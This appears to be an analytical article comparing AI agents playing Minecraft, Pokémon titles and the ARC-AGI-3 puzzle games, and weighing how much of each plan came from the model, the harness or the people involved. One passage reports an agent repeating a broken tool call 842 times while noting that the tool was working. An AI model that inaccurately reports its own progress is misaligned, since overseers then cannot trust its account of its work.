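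Its program recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds to work out its direction. On the map, the first line started at x = 17.5, z = −164.526, and for each block of distance it moved 0.323733 in x and −0.946149 in z. If the second line starts at (x₂, z₂) and moves by (u, w) per block, the crossing point satisfies

17.5 + 0.323733 t₁ = x₂ + u t₂

−164.526 − 0.946149 t₁ = z₂ + w t₂

where t₁ and t₂ are the distances along the two lines. With two equations and two unknowns, the program could solve for both. The first line reaches the crossing after about 1,280 blocks, at x = 432, z = −1,376. The actual portal room was at x = 463, z = −1,406, which is 31 blocks away in one direction and 30 in the other. By Pythagoras that makes an error of about 43 blocks, or 43 metres in the game's scale.

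Experienced players use the same method, so Gemini's training data may well have included it. But nobody had given the agent a tool for it. The agent had to identify the stronghold's position as the missing information, collect the right measurements and write the program.

The rest of this step nearly failed. An agent called auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes to the stronghold. Both auratian and janesick then told a teammate exactly where the dropped eyes were and when they would disappear, and the teammate collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

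### The healing crystals

The team spent nearly half its time in the End, where the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state from the game, including its current behaviour phase number, and wrote rules for themselves, such as to approach only while it was perched. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void so that the game would unload the empty dimension and reset the dragon.

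About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that none of this was working because the ten crystals on the pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out that an agent could reach each crystal by stacking dirt beside the pillar and climbing up, then punch the crystal and dig back down. The agents destroyed all ten over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

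The crystals provide the run's best evidence about subgoals, and that evidence is mixed. The agents had fought for more than seven hours without an essential step that any guide to the dragon explains. Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini has extensive knowledge of Minecraft, but this didn't guarantee that the agents would use it in their plan. They did eventually find the missing step, without a reward or a prompt that pointed to it. They traced a failure to its cause and broke the solution into actions they could already perform. This is task decomposition in the ordinary sense, although the underlying fact probably came from the training data.

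### What the DeepMind team supplied

The order of the steps did not come from the prompt, rewards during the run or a hand-written list, but people still helped in other ways.

Mineflayer supplied much of the abstraction by letting a program tell the character to walk to a point, dig a block or craft an item. The add-on plans the walking route. It also reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, including ore that a human player couldn't see behind solid rock. The agents therefore avoided most of the perception and fine control that made getting a diamond hard for VPT and Dreamer 4.

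The general instructions asked the agents to check the result of each action, try new tools on short tasks, build reusable tools, and record lessons in the shared memory. The agents compacted their histories when these grew too long, and the instructions told them to save their next steps first. Voyager's designers had built similar habits into a fixed cycle, whereas the Gemini agents decided for themselves what to build and when. They wrote 42 helper functions. One of these functions appears in 655 programs and fixed a quirk of Mineflayer's crafting that an agent had noticed 19 minutes in. The agents organised this skill library themselves, but they didn't come up with the idea of keeping one.

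The agents also had a web-search tool. None of their game programs made a network request, and no references to web sources appeared in the programs or the chat. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the agents didn't look up a guide during the run.

Gemini had learned about Minecraft in training, just as a model playing Pokémon has usually seen walkthroughs. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the run tests whether an agent can turn what it knows into working programs and teamwork over a day, not whether it can play an unfamiliar game.

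The team played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill. Six server restarts paused the world for about 20 minutes in total. This was a single run, the first that the researchers launched, so it gives no success rate. The server logged every program, message and death, which makes the record unusually complete, but the account comes from the company that makes the model.

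### Other attempts on the dragon

Faldor and colleagues call their run the first end-to-end completion of Minecraft by AI agents without a pre-selected world or game-specific tools written by people. Other systems had already killed the dragon, so those qualifications matter. Briefly's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Finally Completes Hardcore Minecraft, But Some Aren't Happy* reports an earlier completion by an AI character that streams its games. Two projects from September 2026 are easier to compare.

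In one case, a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the Ender Dragon on Normal difficulty using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. These tools handled much of the work of turning decisions into actions, which the Gemini agents had to program themselves.

In the other, the engineer Ronak Malde combined GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a small, fast model that chooses among given actions. ASCII.jp (2026) reports that they finished in 8 minutes and 43 seconds for less than a dollar. Astra set the goals in 35 calls, Jev picked the immediate actions in 131, and Mineflayer carried them out. But Malde had selected the world and the route in advance and used known coordinates, and the game ran on Peaceful difficulty. The system therefore did not have to solve several problems that had taken the Gemini team hours, including finding the stronghold.

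Vals AI, an evaluation company, gave Astra a much harder test that month. Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* (2026) describes a 141-hour livestreamed run. Astra built a semi-automatic blaze farm, collected six blaze rods, and killed more than six Endermen to get three pearls. It put its valuables in a chest, but a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and Astra's bed. Astra spent the next several hours farming potatoes and never reached the dragon.

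Since one rod makes two portions of powder, Astra had enough powder for twelve eyes but enough pearls for only three. It was following the right route but was far from finishing. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* says that losing the bed also erased the point where the character would return after dying. The potato farming is better evidence of a planning failure than of the sadness or defeat the press described, because Astra had already found a workable route once and could have begun to rebuild its supplies.

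Astra's notes suggest that storing the items was a mistake. It told itself to always carry critical items "with keepInventory", a setting that lets players keep their belongings when they die. If that setting was on, the items would have been safer in Astra's inventory than in an unguarded chest. Other notes suggest that Astra was playing from the screen image. It reminded itself that a tall green thing was sugar cane, not a creeper, and that it shouldn't waste another night chasing dark pink pixels, which turned out to be pigs. A Mineflayer program would have received the names of the plant and the animals as text.

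The four runs differ in nearly everything that affects the result:

| Run | Players | Interface | World | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Four | Self-written programs, structured game data | Random, Easy | Dragon killed in 27 h 14 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | One | 37 ready-made tools | Normal | Dragon killed |
| Astra with Jev | One | Choice among given actions, structured game data | Selected in advance, Peaceful | Dragon killed in 8 min 43 s |
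| Astra, Vals AI | One | Apparently the screen | Monsters present | Not reached in 141 h |

The Gemini and Astra runs took place under different conditions, so they don't show that Gemini plans better. The Gemini team had about 109 player-hours in its 27 hours, and teammates could recover lost items, whereas Astra was alone when its chest blew up. The table also includes two Astra runs with opposite results. Both used the same model, but in the faster run people had chosen the route and software handled the movements.

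## Pokémon: how much of the plan came from the harness

In Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s, the player catches and trains creatures and wins a badge from each of eight gym leaders. The player then crosses a cave called Victory Road and battles four strong trainers called the Elite Four, then a champion, and must beat them all. A person needs about 25 hours to finish.

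The game suits a study of planning because it locks areas until the player has the right item or skill, and the item may be somewhere the player visited hours earlier. In Victory Road, for example, the player has to push boulders onto switches, which requires a move called Strength. A warden gives the player this move in exchange for his gold teeth, which are in a park called the Safari Zone, so anyone who missed them there has to go back. Players have some choice in the order of many other steps.

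Pokémon is still a flawed test of planning. Published walkthroughs list the steps in order, and a model that plans well may fail because it can't make out old pixel art. A full playthrough also takes so long that teams rarely repeat one. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) adds that projects report their results in "steps", "actions" or "turns" without agreeing on what these words mean.

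### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its assistants

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025. Joel Zhang, an engineer who doesn't work for Google, ran the project and broadcast it live. His page about it, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), describes what the harness, the software between the model and the game, supplied:

- It read the character's position, the state of the team and details of the map from the game's memory, and drew a grid over each screenshot.
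- It kept a text map that filled in as the character explored.
- It offered two specialist sub-agents, which were further copies of Gemini with their own instructions. The Pathfinder planned routes, and the Boulder Puzzle Strategist worked out sequences of pushes for Victory Road.
- Every 25 turns, another copy called Guidance Gemini reviewed the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next.
- After roughly every 100 actions, a summary replaced the older messages.

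Guidance Gemini's suggestions included a "walkthrough" based on the model's own knowledge of the game. Zhang considered supplying a real guide but decided against it. The harness therefore helped mostly with perception, navigation and memory, while the order of the towns and quests came largely from the model.

Zhang intervened during this first run. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* mentions that he limited the use of an escape item. He also told Gemini that it had to talk to one character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the game. The run took more than 800 hours, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*. For the second run, Zhang settled the harness in advance and did not intervene, and Gemini finished in 406 hours. Gemini was also slightly newer in that run, so the better harness may not account for all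 of the time saved.

*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on Google DeepMind's report, notes that Gemini played about as well without screenshots, since the text already described the scene. Gemini's decisions got worse once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, so the regular summaries probably improved its decisions as well as saving money. Even with the summaries, Gemini sometimes failed to use the Pathfinder when its creatures were close to defeat.

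Claude played Pokémon Red in a rival livestream. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* (2025) compared the two when Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000. Gemini was clearly ahead, but it was also receiving more detailed labels and a text map, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model planned better.

### Gemini builds its own assistants

Zhang's later harnesses gave Gemini fewer ready-made parts. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemini finished Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow, on hard mode in August 2025. The harness no longer included the two specialists. Gemini had general tools for running code, editing notes and defining sub-agents, and used them to build its own assistants.

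One assistant chose moves in battle. Gemini needed nearly 20 attempts at the Elite Four before it beat the champion, and it kept revising this assistant's instructions during those attempts. The instructions began as a long chain of checks. After several rewrites, they had a main agent hand the decision to five smaller checks. Dividing a decision this way is task decomposition, but on a smaller scale than planning a route through the game.

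Building its own tools also gave Gemini new ways to fail. It once tried to fly to the Power Plant, which the game doesn't allow. It wrote a tool to scroll through the list of destinations, but its requests left out the word that would have run the tool, so the game just moved the cursor down. Gemini sent the same faulty request 842 times and kept noting that the tool was working. After 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, it reached the end of the list, concluded that it couldn't fly to the Power Plant, and set off on foot.

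Reaching the Power Plant was a reasonable subgoal. The trouble came from one false assumption about the game and another about the tool, neither of which Gemini checked against the screen. Voyager ran a separate check after each Minecraft program to catch mistakes of this kind.

Pokémon Crystal, which Gemini finished in November 2025, provided rarer evidence because two models played it in the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The biggest difference came in a lighthouse where the player has to go through a pit to progress. Gemini 3 Pro first treated the pits as dangerous but tried one after running out of safer ideas, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went round in circles and took 16,403 turns to earn the next badge. A better harness wouldn't necessarily have helped the older model, because its problem was a series of bad assumptions.

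In spring 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue again, this time without the text map, the ready-made specialists or a list of walkable squares, though it could still write its own programs for finding routes.

### Where the Claude runs got stuck

Claude's harness was thinner than Gemini's from the start. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has run the Pokémon Red stream since early 2025, and its viewers have kept close track of where each model got stuck. Their observations are informal, but they cover hundreds of thousands of steps. These were the worst obstacles:

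| Obstacle | Model | What went wrong | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silph Co., an office tower | Claude Opus 4.5 | Overlooked or ignored the Card Key on the floor | About 50,000 steps |
| Cinnabar Mansion | Claude Opus 4.5 | Couldn't work out which barriers each switch moved | 112,000 steps |
| Victory Road | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Didn't recognise the switches for the boulders | Neither got through |

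Opus 4.5 struggled to get the Card Key because its perception, memory and planning all failed. It often didn't see items on the ground, even though the harness labelled them. When it did notice the key, it tended to mistake it for an irrelevant character, and it assumed items on the ground were worthless. The tower has many floors, and the model's notes were too poor to keep track of them all, so it searched the same places for weeks. It finally picked up the key on a random visit, for no apparent reason.

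Cinnabar Mansion mostly tested memory and reasoning about cause and effect. A player has to press a switch, see which barriers changed, and remember the result. Opus 4.5 wrote false conclusions in its notes and later relied on them, so taking more notes could make it do worse.

The clearest planning mistake did far less damage because Opus 4.5 had good notes. It left the Safari Zone without the gold teeth, although it had mentioned earlier that it would need them. Much later, it found that it couldn't move boulders without Strength, and it used its notes to get back to the right place quickly.

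In Victory Road, Opus 4.5 seemed unable to detect the switches at all. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing a boulder onto every square it could reach, which suggested that it couldn't detect them either. Yet it sometimes described one floor tile as different, then dismissed it as decoration. A player who knows that a boulder must go somewhere should suspect the one odd tile. Opus 4.6 once saved a description of a switch, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files.

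Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. It had also become quicker to give up on a tactic that wasn't working. This helped inside a puzzle but could waste time elsewhere, because Claude would abandon a cave it could solve. For example, it left one dark tunnel to fetch a move that lights up caves. A human player would want that move, but Claude didn't need it because the harness already marked the squares where it could walk.

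The harness had changed along with the model. David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who runs the stream, had added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and had let the model press more buttons in one step. He had also removed some earlier help, including hints about the graphics and a second copy of Claude that criticised the first. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming, so the zoom tool probably didn't determine the result. But longer button sequences reduce the number of steps, so step counts are a poor measure of progress between models. Nobody has run the older models in the newer harness.

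### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model played from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* contrasts this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which needed an overlay to interpret the screen in 2025.

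The announcement doesn't give the number of steps or attempts, the cost or the code. The game is too long to fit in a model's working context, so the harness presumably still kept notes or summaries. Even so, if the description is accurate, a strong enough model no longer needs software to show it where the walls are, and it took little more than a year for the map data, overlays and specialists to all become unnecessary for such a model.

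### Testing the harness and the model separately

These livestreams always changed several things at once. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues built a benchmark to separate their effects, using the opening of Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym. They describe each system by five features: the information it gives the model about the game, the tools it offers, how it stores memories, how it gives feedback, and whether the model was trained for the task. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so slow reasoning uses up game time.

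Without a harness, leading models completed almost none of the 15 milestones. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Agents also did badly in general coding harnesses such as Claude Code, where they lost track of their progress in the game. The same models succeeded in a harness built for Pokémon. *Research Notes* (2025), which describes informal runs of three models on a shared harness, had also found that results depended heavily on the tools.

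Models with the same harness still took different amounts of time. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours and 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player took 1 hour and 22 minutes.

The team also ran a competition in 2025, in which 6 of 22 teams completed the route. The leading entries got their order of steps from quite different places:

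| Team | Time to first badge | Where the order came from |
|---|---|---|
| Heatz | 40 min 13 s | Subgoals written by a language model |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | 1 h 14 min 43 s | Milestone rewards and a record of milestones reached |
| Anthonys | 1 h 29 min 17 s | Seven phases, each with its own prompt |
| Deepest (fifth) | 2 h 04 min 29 s | A guidebook with advice for each milestone |

Heatz's system is the most interesting for task decomposition. A language model divided the route into subgoals and wrote a short program to test whether each one was complete. It then wrote a script to reach each subgoal. If a script failed, the model read a summary of what had gone wrong and revised either the script or the subgoal. Small neural networks then learned to imitate the working scripts and improved on them by reinforcement learning, finding shorter routes and skipping unnecessary battles.

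The ranking doesn't show that these subgoals were better than the ones people supplied. Heatz's networks were fast, which matters a great deal when the game keeps running while the agent chooses an action. Deepest needed only 649 actions to Heatz's 1,608 but spent much longer on each. The language model may also have picked up the opening of Emerald from guides, and Deepest's guidebook covered it too.

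### A harness that the model rewrites

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues wrote that a model needs a harness to make any progress in the game. Two months later, Karten, Zhang and colleagues tested how far a model could get with a minimal harness, and whether it could build a better one while it played. Their results suggest that the earlier claim was too strong.

Their minimal harness provides a screenshot, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a general prompt. It has no long-term memory, sub-agents or prewritten skills. The expert harness adds people's best tools, including a route finder, a damage calculator and a curated list of objectives. The self-built version, called Continual Harness, starts from the minimal one and repeats this cycle:

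1. The agent plays for a set number of steps.
2. A "refiner", which is the same model with a different job, reads the record of those steps. It looks for signs of trouble, such as walking in loops, failed tool calls, goals that are getting no closer and places the agent should have explored.
3. The refiner rewrites the agent's prompt to deal with these problems.
4. It adds, edits or deletes sub-agents, skills and memories. It might turn a successful series of actions into a program, for example, or repair a program that crashed.
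5. The agent continues from the same point in the game.

Unlike most methods for improving prompts, Continual Harness never restarts the task after a change, so it can respond to problems that appear only late in a game. People designed the cycle and chose the four things it may change, but they didn't include a route through the game.

On Emerald, the team measured progress over 31 milestones, up to the third gym, in runs that lasted 24 hours. These are typical results for three versions of Gemini:

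| Model | Minimal harness | Self-built harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13%, for a similar cost or more |

The Flash figure for the self-built harness comes from runs that started with a harness from an earlier run, and Flash's results varied widely. Flash-Lite did worse when it could rewrite its own harness, so a model has to be fairly capable before this option helps it.

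Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is the clearest evidence of who supplied the plan. The model completed 98% of the milestones without a list of objectives, so it must have remembered their order or worked it out. The text map was still a substantial help, and may explain part of the difference from the earlier result of almost zero.

The self-built harness mainly improved walking. The agent wrote programs for finding routes, and the refiner repaired them during play. At first, these programs fell short of the best possible route by nearly half, but the gap soon dropped below 10%. Karten, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain over the minimal harness to such skills. Measured in button presses, the self-built harness closed more than half the gap between the minimal harness and the expert one. The remaining difference was mainly in dialogue-heavy gyms and long battles.

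A related Princeton thesis, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), found that self-built harnesses matched or beat the expert's efficiency for about the first 80% of the route. It also found that starting a new run with the harness from an earlier one sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but the agent did worse in the harder parts when it could no longer revise the harness.

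Agents never used most of the skills they created, and in runs that started from nothing they seldom looked up their saved memories. The evidence on inheriting a harness is inconsistent for Pokémon Red. The main text of *Continual Harness* reports that agents that kept revising an inherited harness reached every milestone faster than those that started from nothing, but the appendix says the agents with the inherited harness fell behind even the minimal harness after they stopped using the inherited sub-agents.

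### Jev and its list of options

In September 2026, Jev, the small decision model that had also helped beat Minecraft's dragon, finished Pokémon Red in less than a week. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* explains that the harness gave Jev some facts and a list of options, and Jev chose one. Jev never looked at the screen or wrote any text.

Claude Opus 5 read the game log and changed the options or their wording when Jev got stuck. Andrew Boyd, the developer, also used tips from viewers to improve the list of options. Most of the 474 entries in the project's change log describe a failure and its fix. Jev walked into one closed entrance 53 times and used the same ladder 124 times in ten minutes.

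Continual Harness also repairs itself after failures, but the model playing the game has to diagnose its own mistakes. In the Jev run, the developer, the audience and a much more capable model diagnosed the failures. A list of only sensible next steps already includes much of the plan, and each revision could add a little more. The victory shows that Jev can choose well among options that others prepared.

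Another developer, Christian Mathiesen, ran something close to a test of this. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left Pallet Town, where the game begins. He then switched to a harness that lists the legal options. Language models playing NetHack likewise got further with ready-made skills than with individual keys.

### Oak's Parcel

Fable 5 received no such list, but its training data included text about the game. The blogger Qingze Hu found evidence of this while trying to reproduce Anthropic's result. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) describes a harness that shows the model one screenshot per turn and its own notes. The model can press buttons and rewrite the notes, and every 20 turns a summary replaces its history. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed and told the model not to rely on its prior knowledge of Pokémon.

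Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The run shows that the model could make real progress from screenshots, but Hu stopped it at 2,000 turns, so it doesn't confirm that Fable 5 could finish the game this way.

On turn 78, just after choosing its first creature, the model wrote a plan in its notes to win a battle against its rival, walk north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak in exchange for a Pokédex. The steps were correct and in the right order. The parcel first came up in the game on turn 219, when a shop clerk handed it over.

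Telling the model to ignore its memories clearly hadn't removed them, and it is hard to see how it could, since a player needs some prior knowledge even to recognise a dialogue box. Hu therefore argues that a harness that provides only screenshots ensures that the software hasn't supplied the plan, but the model may already know one.

However, a model can have the right plan and still be unable to carry it out. Models already had a lot of knowledge about Pokémon when they scored almost nothing in Emerald without a harness. In another informal run, Fable 5 failed to get past the first road of Pokémon Crystal in 763 turns, even though Hu restarted the game several times. It had the right destination and recognized that it could jump down the ledges but not climb them, but it couldn't find a way through.

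### A fan-made game without a familiar guide

Hu then ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a little-known fan-made game from January 2026. *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), Hu's account of the attempt, compares it with the FireRed run after 2,000 turns each:

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge and part of Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
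| Equivalent time for a human player | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

The model still set subgoals. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a battle plan, trained its Pokémon and won the rematch. Training before a rematch is common knowledge about such games, but no guide prescribed that step at that point.

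Fable 5 had much more trouble connecting a goal to a place. On turn 456 it stood in front of a building that it described as looking like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures, and walked on. On turn 1,570 it received a quest that required it to visit the Pokémon Center. It identified the right next step but had lost the building's location. It went back to its starting base instead, and near the end of the run its notes still contained guesses about where the building might be.

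Hu treats the threefold difference in progress as a rough measure of how much memorised walkthroughs helped. That reads too much into one run of each game, as Hu partly concedes. The fan-made game begins near a confusing warehouse, while FireRed begins in a small, simple town, so a model with no memory of either game would probably have found FireRed easier.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) provides more systematic evidence because it tests both what models remember and how they play. Leading models recalled nearly all the steps needed to progress through Red and Crystal, but less than 30% of those in fan-made games. The same agent passed several milestones in Red but never left the starting town in Pokémon Brown, a fan-made game. On the first frame of Red, it already set itself a subgoal involving the professor.

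These results support the view that models get much of their route through the official games from memory. They also cast doubt on Hu's suggestion that Fable 5 failed in Crystal because it remembered that game less precisely than FireRed, since models can list Crystal's main steps almost perfectly. A model can know that the next town lies to the west without knowing where the gap in a ledge is, so the failure may have had more to do with finding a path than with knowing the plot.

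Red and Brown differ in their maps as well as their familiarity, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory either. Hu has proposed a cleaner test that keeps FireRed's graphics and rules but rearranges its map. A model that relied on a remembered route would go the wrong way, then have to detect the mistake and make a new plan.

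## Unfamiliar games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, what the shapes on the screen stand for or what counts as winning. Rearranging FireRed's map would make a remembered route useless, but a player would still know what a gym is and why it helps to win there. The foundation's designers invented the ARC-AGI-3 games for this test, so when they were released there were no published guides that a model could have read.

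### The games and the people who tested them

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a screen of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has several levels, and the clearest sign of success is the start of the next level.

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line. The player has to discover this and that winning means covering every yellow target. The third level adds a mirror line that the player can move.

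The designers assumed only very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that a million random moves would not win any level after the first.

People did arrange each game's levels as a small curriculum, with an easy first level and later levels that combine ideas from earlier ones. Human players get the same curriculum, though, and nobody provides subgoals, intermediate rewards or a list of steps within a level.

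Ten people tried each candidate game, drawn from 486 members of the public. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level the first time they played it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it, not that a typical person can solve them all.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so public and private scores aren't interchangeable.

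### A score for using few moves

The score measures how many actions a player needs, compared with people. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the number of actions used by the median player among those who finished it. If an agent takes *a* actions, its level score is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. Someone who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and someone who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count.

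Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Suppose an agent plays such a game as follows:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0.0 |

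The agent finished four of the five levels but scored 31.7% for the game. Another agent could finish all five, taking twice the baseline on each, and score only 25%. An agent with a total of 30% could therefore have solved a few games efficiently or nearly all of them inefficiently, and not necessarily 30% of them.

This makes the score a better test of planning than a count of wins. A program that tries every button until something works may eventually finish a level, but it will score almost nothing. Official runs also stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as humans do.

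### From under 1% to 62.7%

When the foundation released the games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among language models on the semi-private set, with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In a preview competition the previous summer, much smaller systems had done better on three hidden games by exploring them systematically. The winner, which scored 12.58%, learned to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen, somewhat like Go-Explore's archive.

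Language models then improved quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these language-model scores come from the same minimal software, which ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness.

Hidden games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but not from practising on similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Gemini 3, for example, used those puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although its prompt never mentioned the code. A company could likewise generate many games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from such practice. Like Lake and Baroni's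 training episodes, the practice would teach a general habit of working out new rules, and the model would still have to find the rules and the steps for each game.

### What the harness threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it had already beaten Pokémon FireRed from screenshots. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the way the official harness handled memory. A turn went roughly like this:

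1. The model received the current screen as text, along with a record of earlier turns.
2. It reasoned in private, then wrote a short reply containing its next action.
3. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply, but discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

At the next turn, the model could see what it had done but often not why. It had to interpret the game again before every move. The record was also limited. One screen takes up about 4,000 characters, so the record could hold about 43 screens at most, while a single level can take a person 50 moves.

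When OpenAI kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score for its own model, but ARC Prize later ran a comparison of its own. It tested Astra on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. This table gives the score at each setting for how much the model reasons, and the cost to the nearest thousand dollars:

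| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

More reasoning generally helped a lot with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter, partly because scores with the adapter were already close to the maximum. The bottom row is puzzling because a model that does no private reasoning should have none to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Either the continuous history accounts for much of the gain, or the model reasoned in the visible text instead.

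In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%. Many reports compare that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

### Working memory or a supplied plan?

Neither change gives the model any information about a game. The adapter contains no rules, subgoals or order of steps, and it works the same way in a conversation about tax. It therefore isn't human-engineered sequencing by the definition used for the other systems here. The adapter resembles the log that let GPT-5.6 search its own history in NetHack.

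ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses, because some contain the plan. To show this, it published one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Less extreme harnesses can also fit particular games too closely. When researchers designed general harnesses around three public games and tried them on the others, the results were all or nothing. A Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

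The foundation supports the Standard harness because it gives every model the same simple interface and leaves the model to choose which notes to keep. The foundation believes that a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. Results with the adapter instead show how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both kinds of result.

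Both are reasonable, but the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people on planning, because human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. A person who did might well plan each move sensibly and still make little progress, which wouldn't show that they couldn't put steps in order. The Standard harness also requires the system to write notes good enough to continue from.

### Adding the parts one at a time

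Han and colleagues measured the effect of a harness in smaller steps. They started with Sol in the official harness and added one change after another, using the 25 public games:

| Change, added to all the earlier ones | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, screens as text | 13.3% |
| Screens as images | 47.3% |
| More time and more actions allowed | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8% |
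| Two files for notes, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.1% |
| Every past screen stored, for the model to look up and enlarge | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.0% |

Images more likely helped in the first step by saving space than because Sol's main problem was reading a screen as text. An image takes about 308 tokens and a text screen about 4,000, so using images let more of the game fit into the model's limited record. When the team switched the finished harness back to text, the score stayed about the same, so the size of each gain depends on what the harness already contains.

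The advice to build a model of the game is the closest thing in the table to a human strategy. Together, that advice and the note files came with a gain of only about four points. The large gain came from stored screens. In one game, the board reset, and the model retrieved four screens from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map. With the same harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline.

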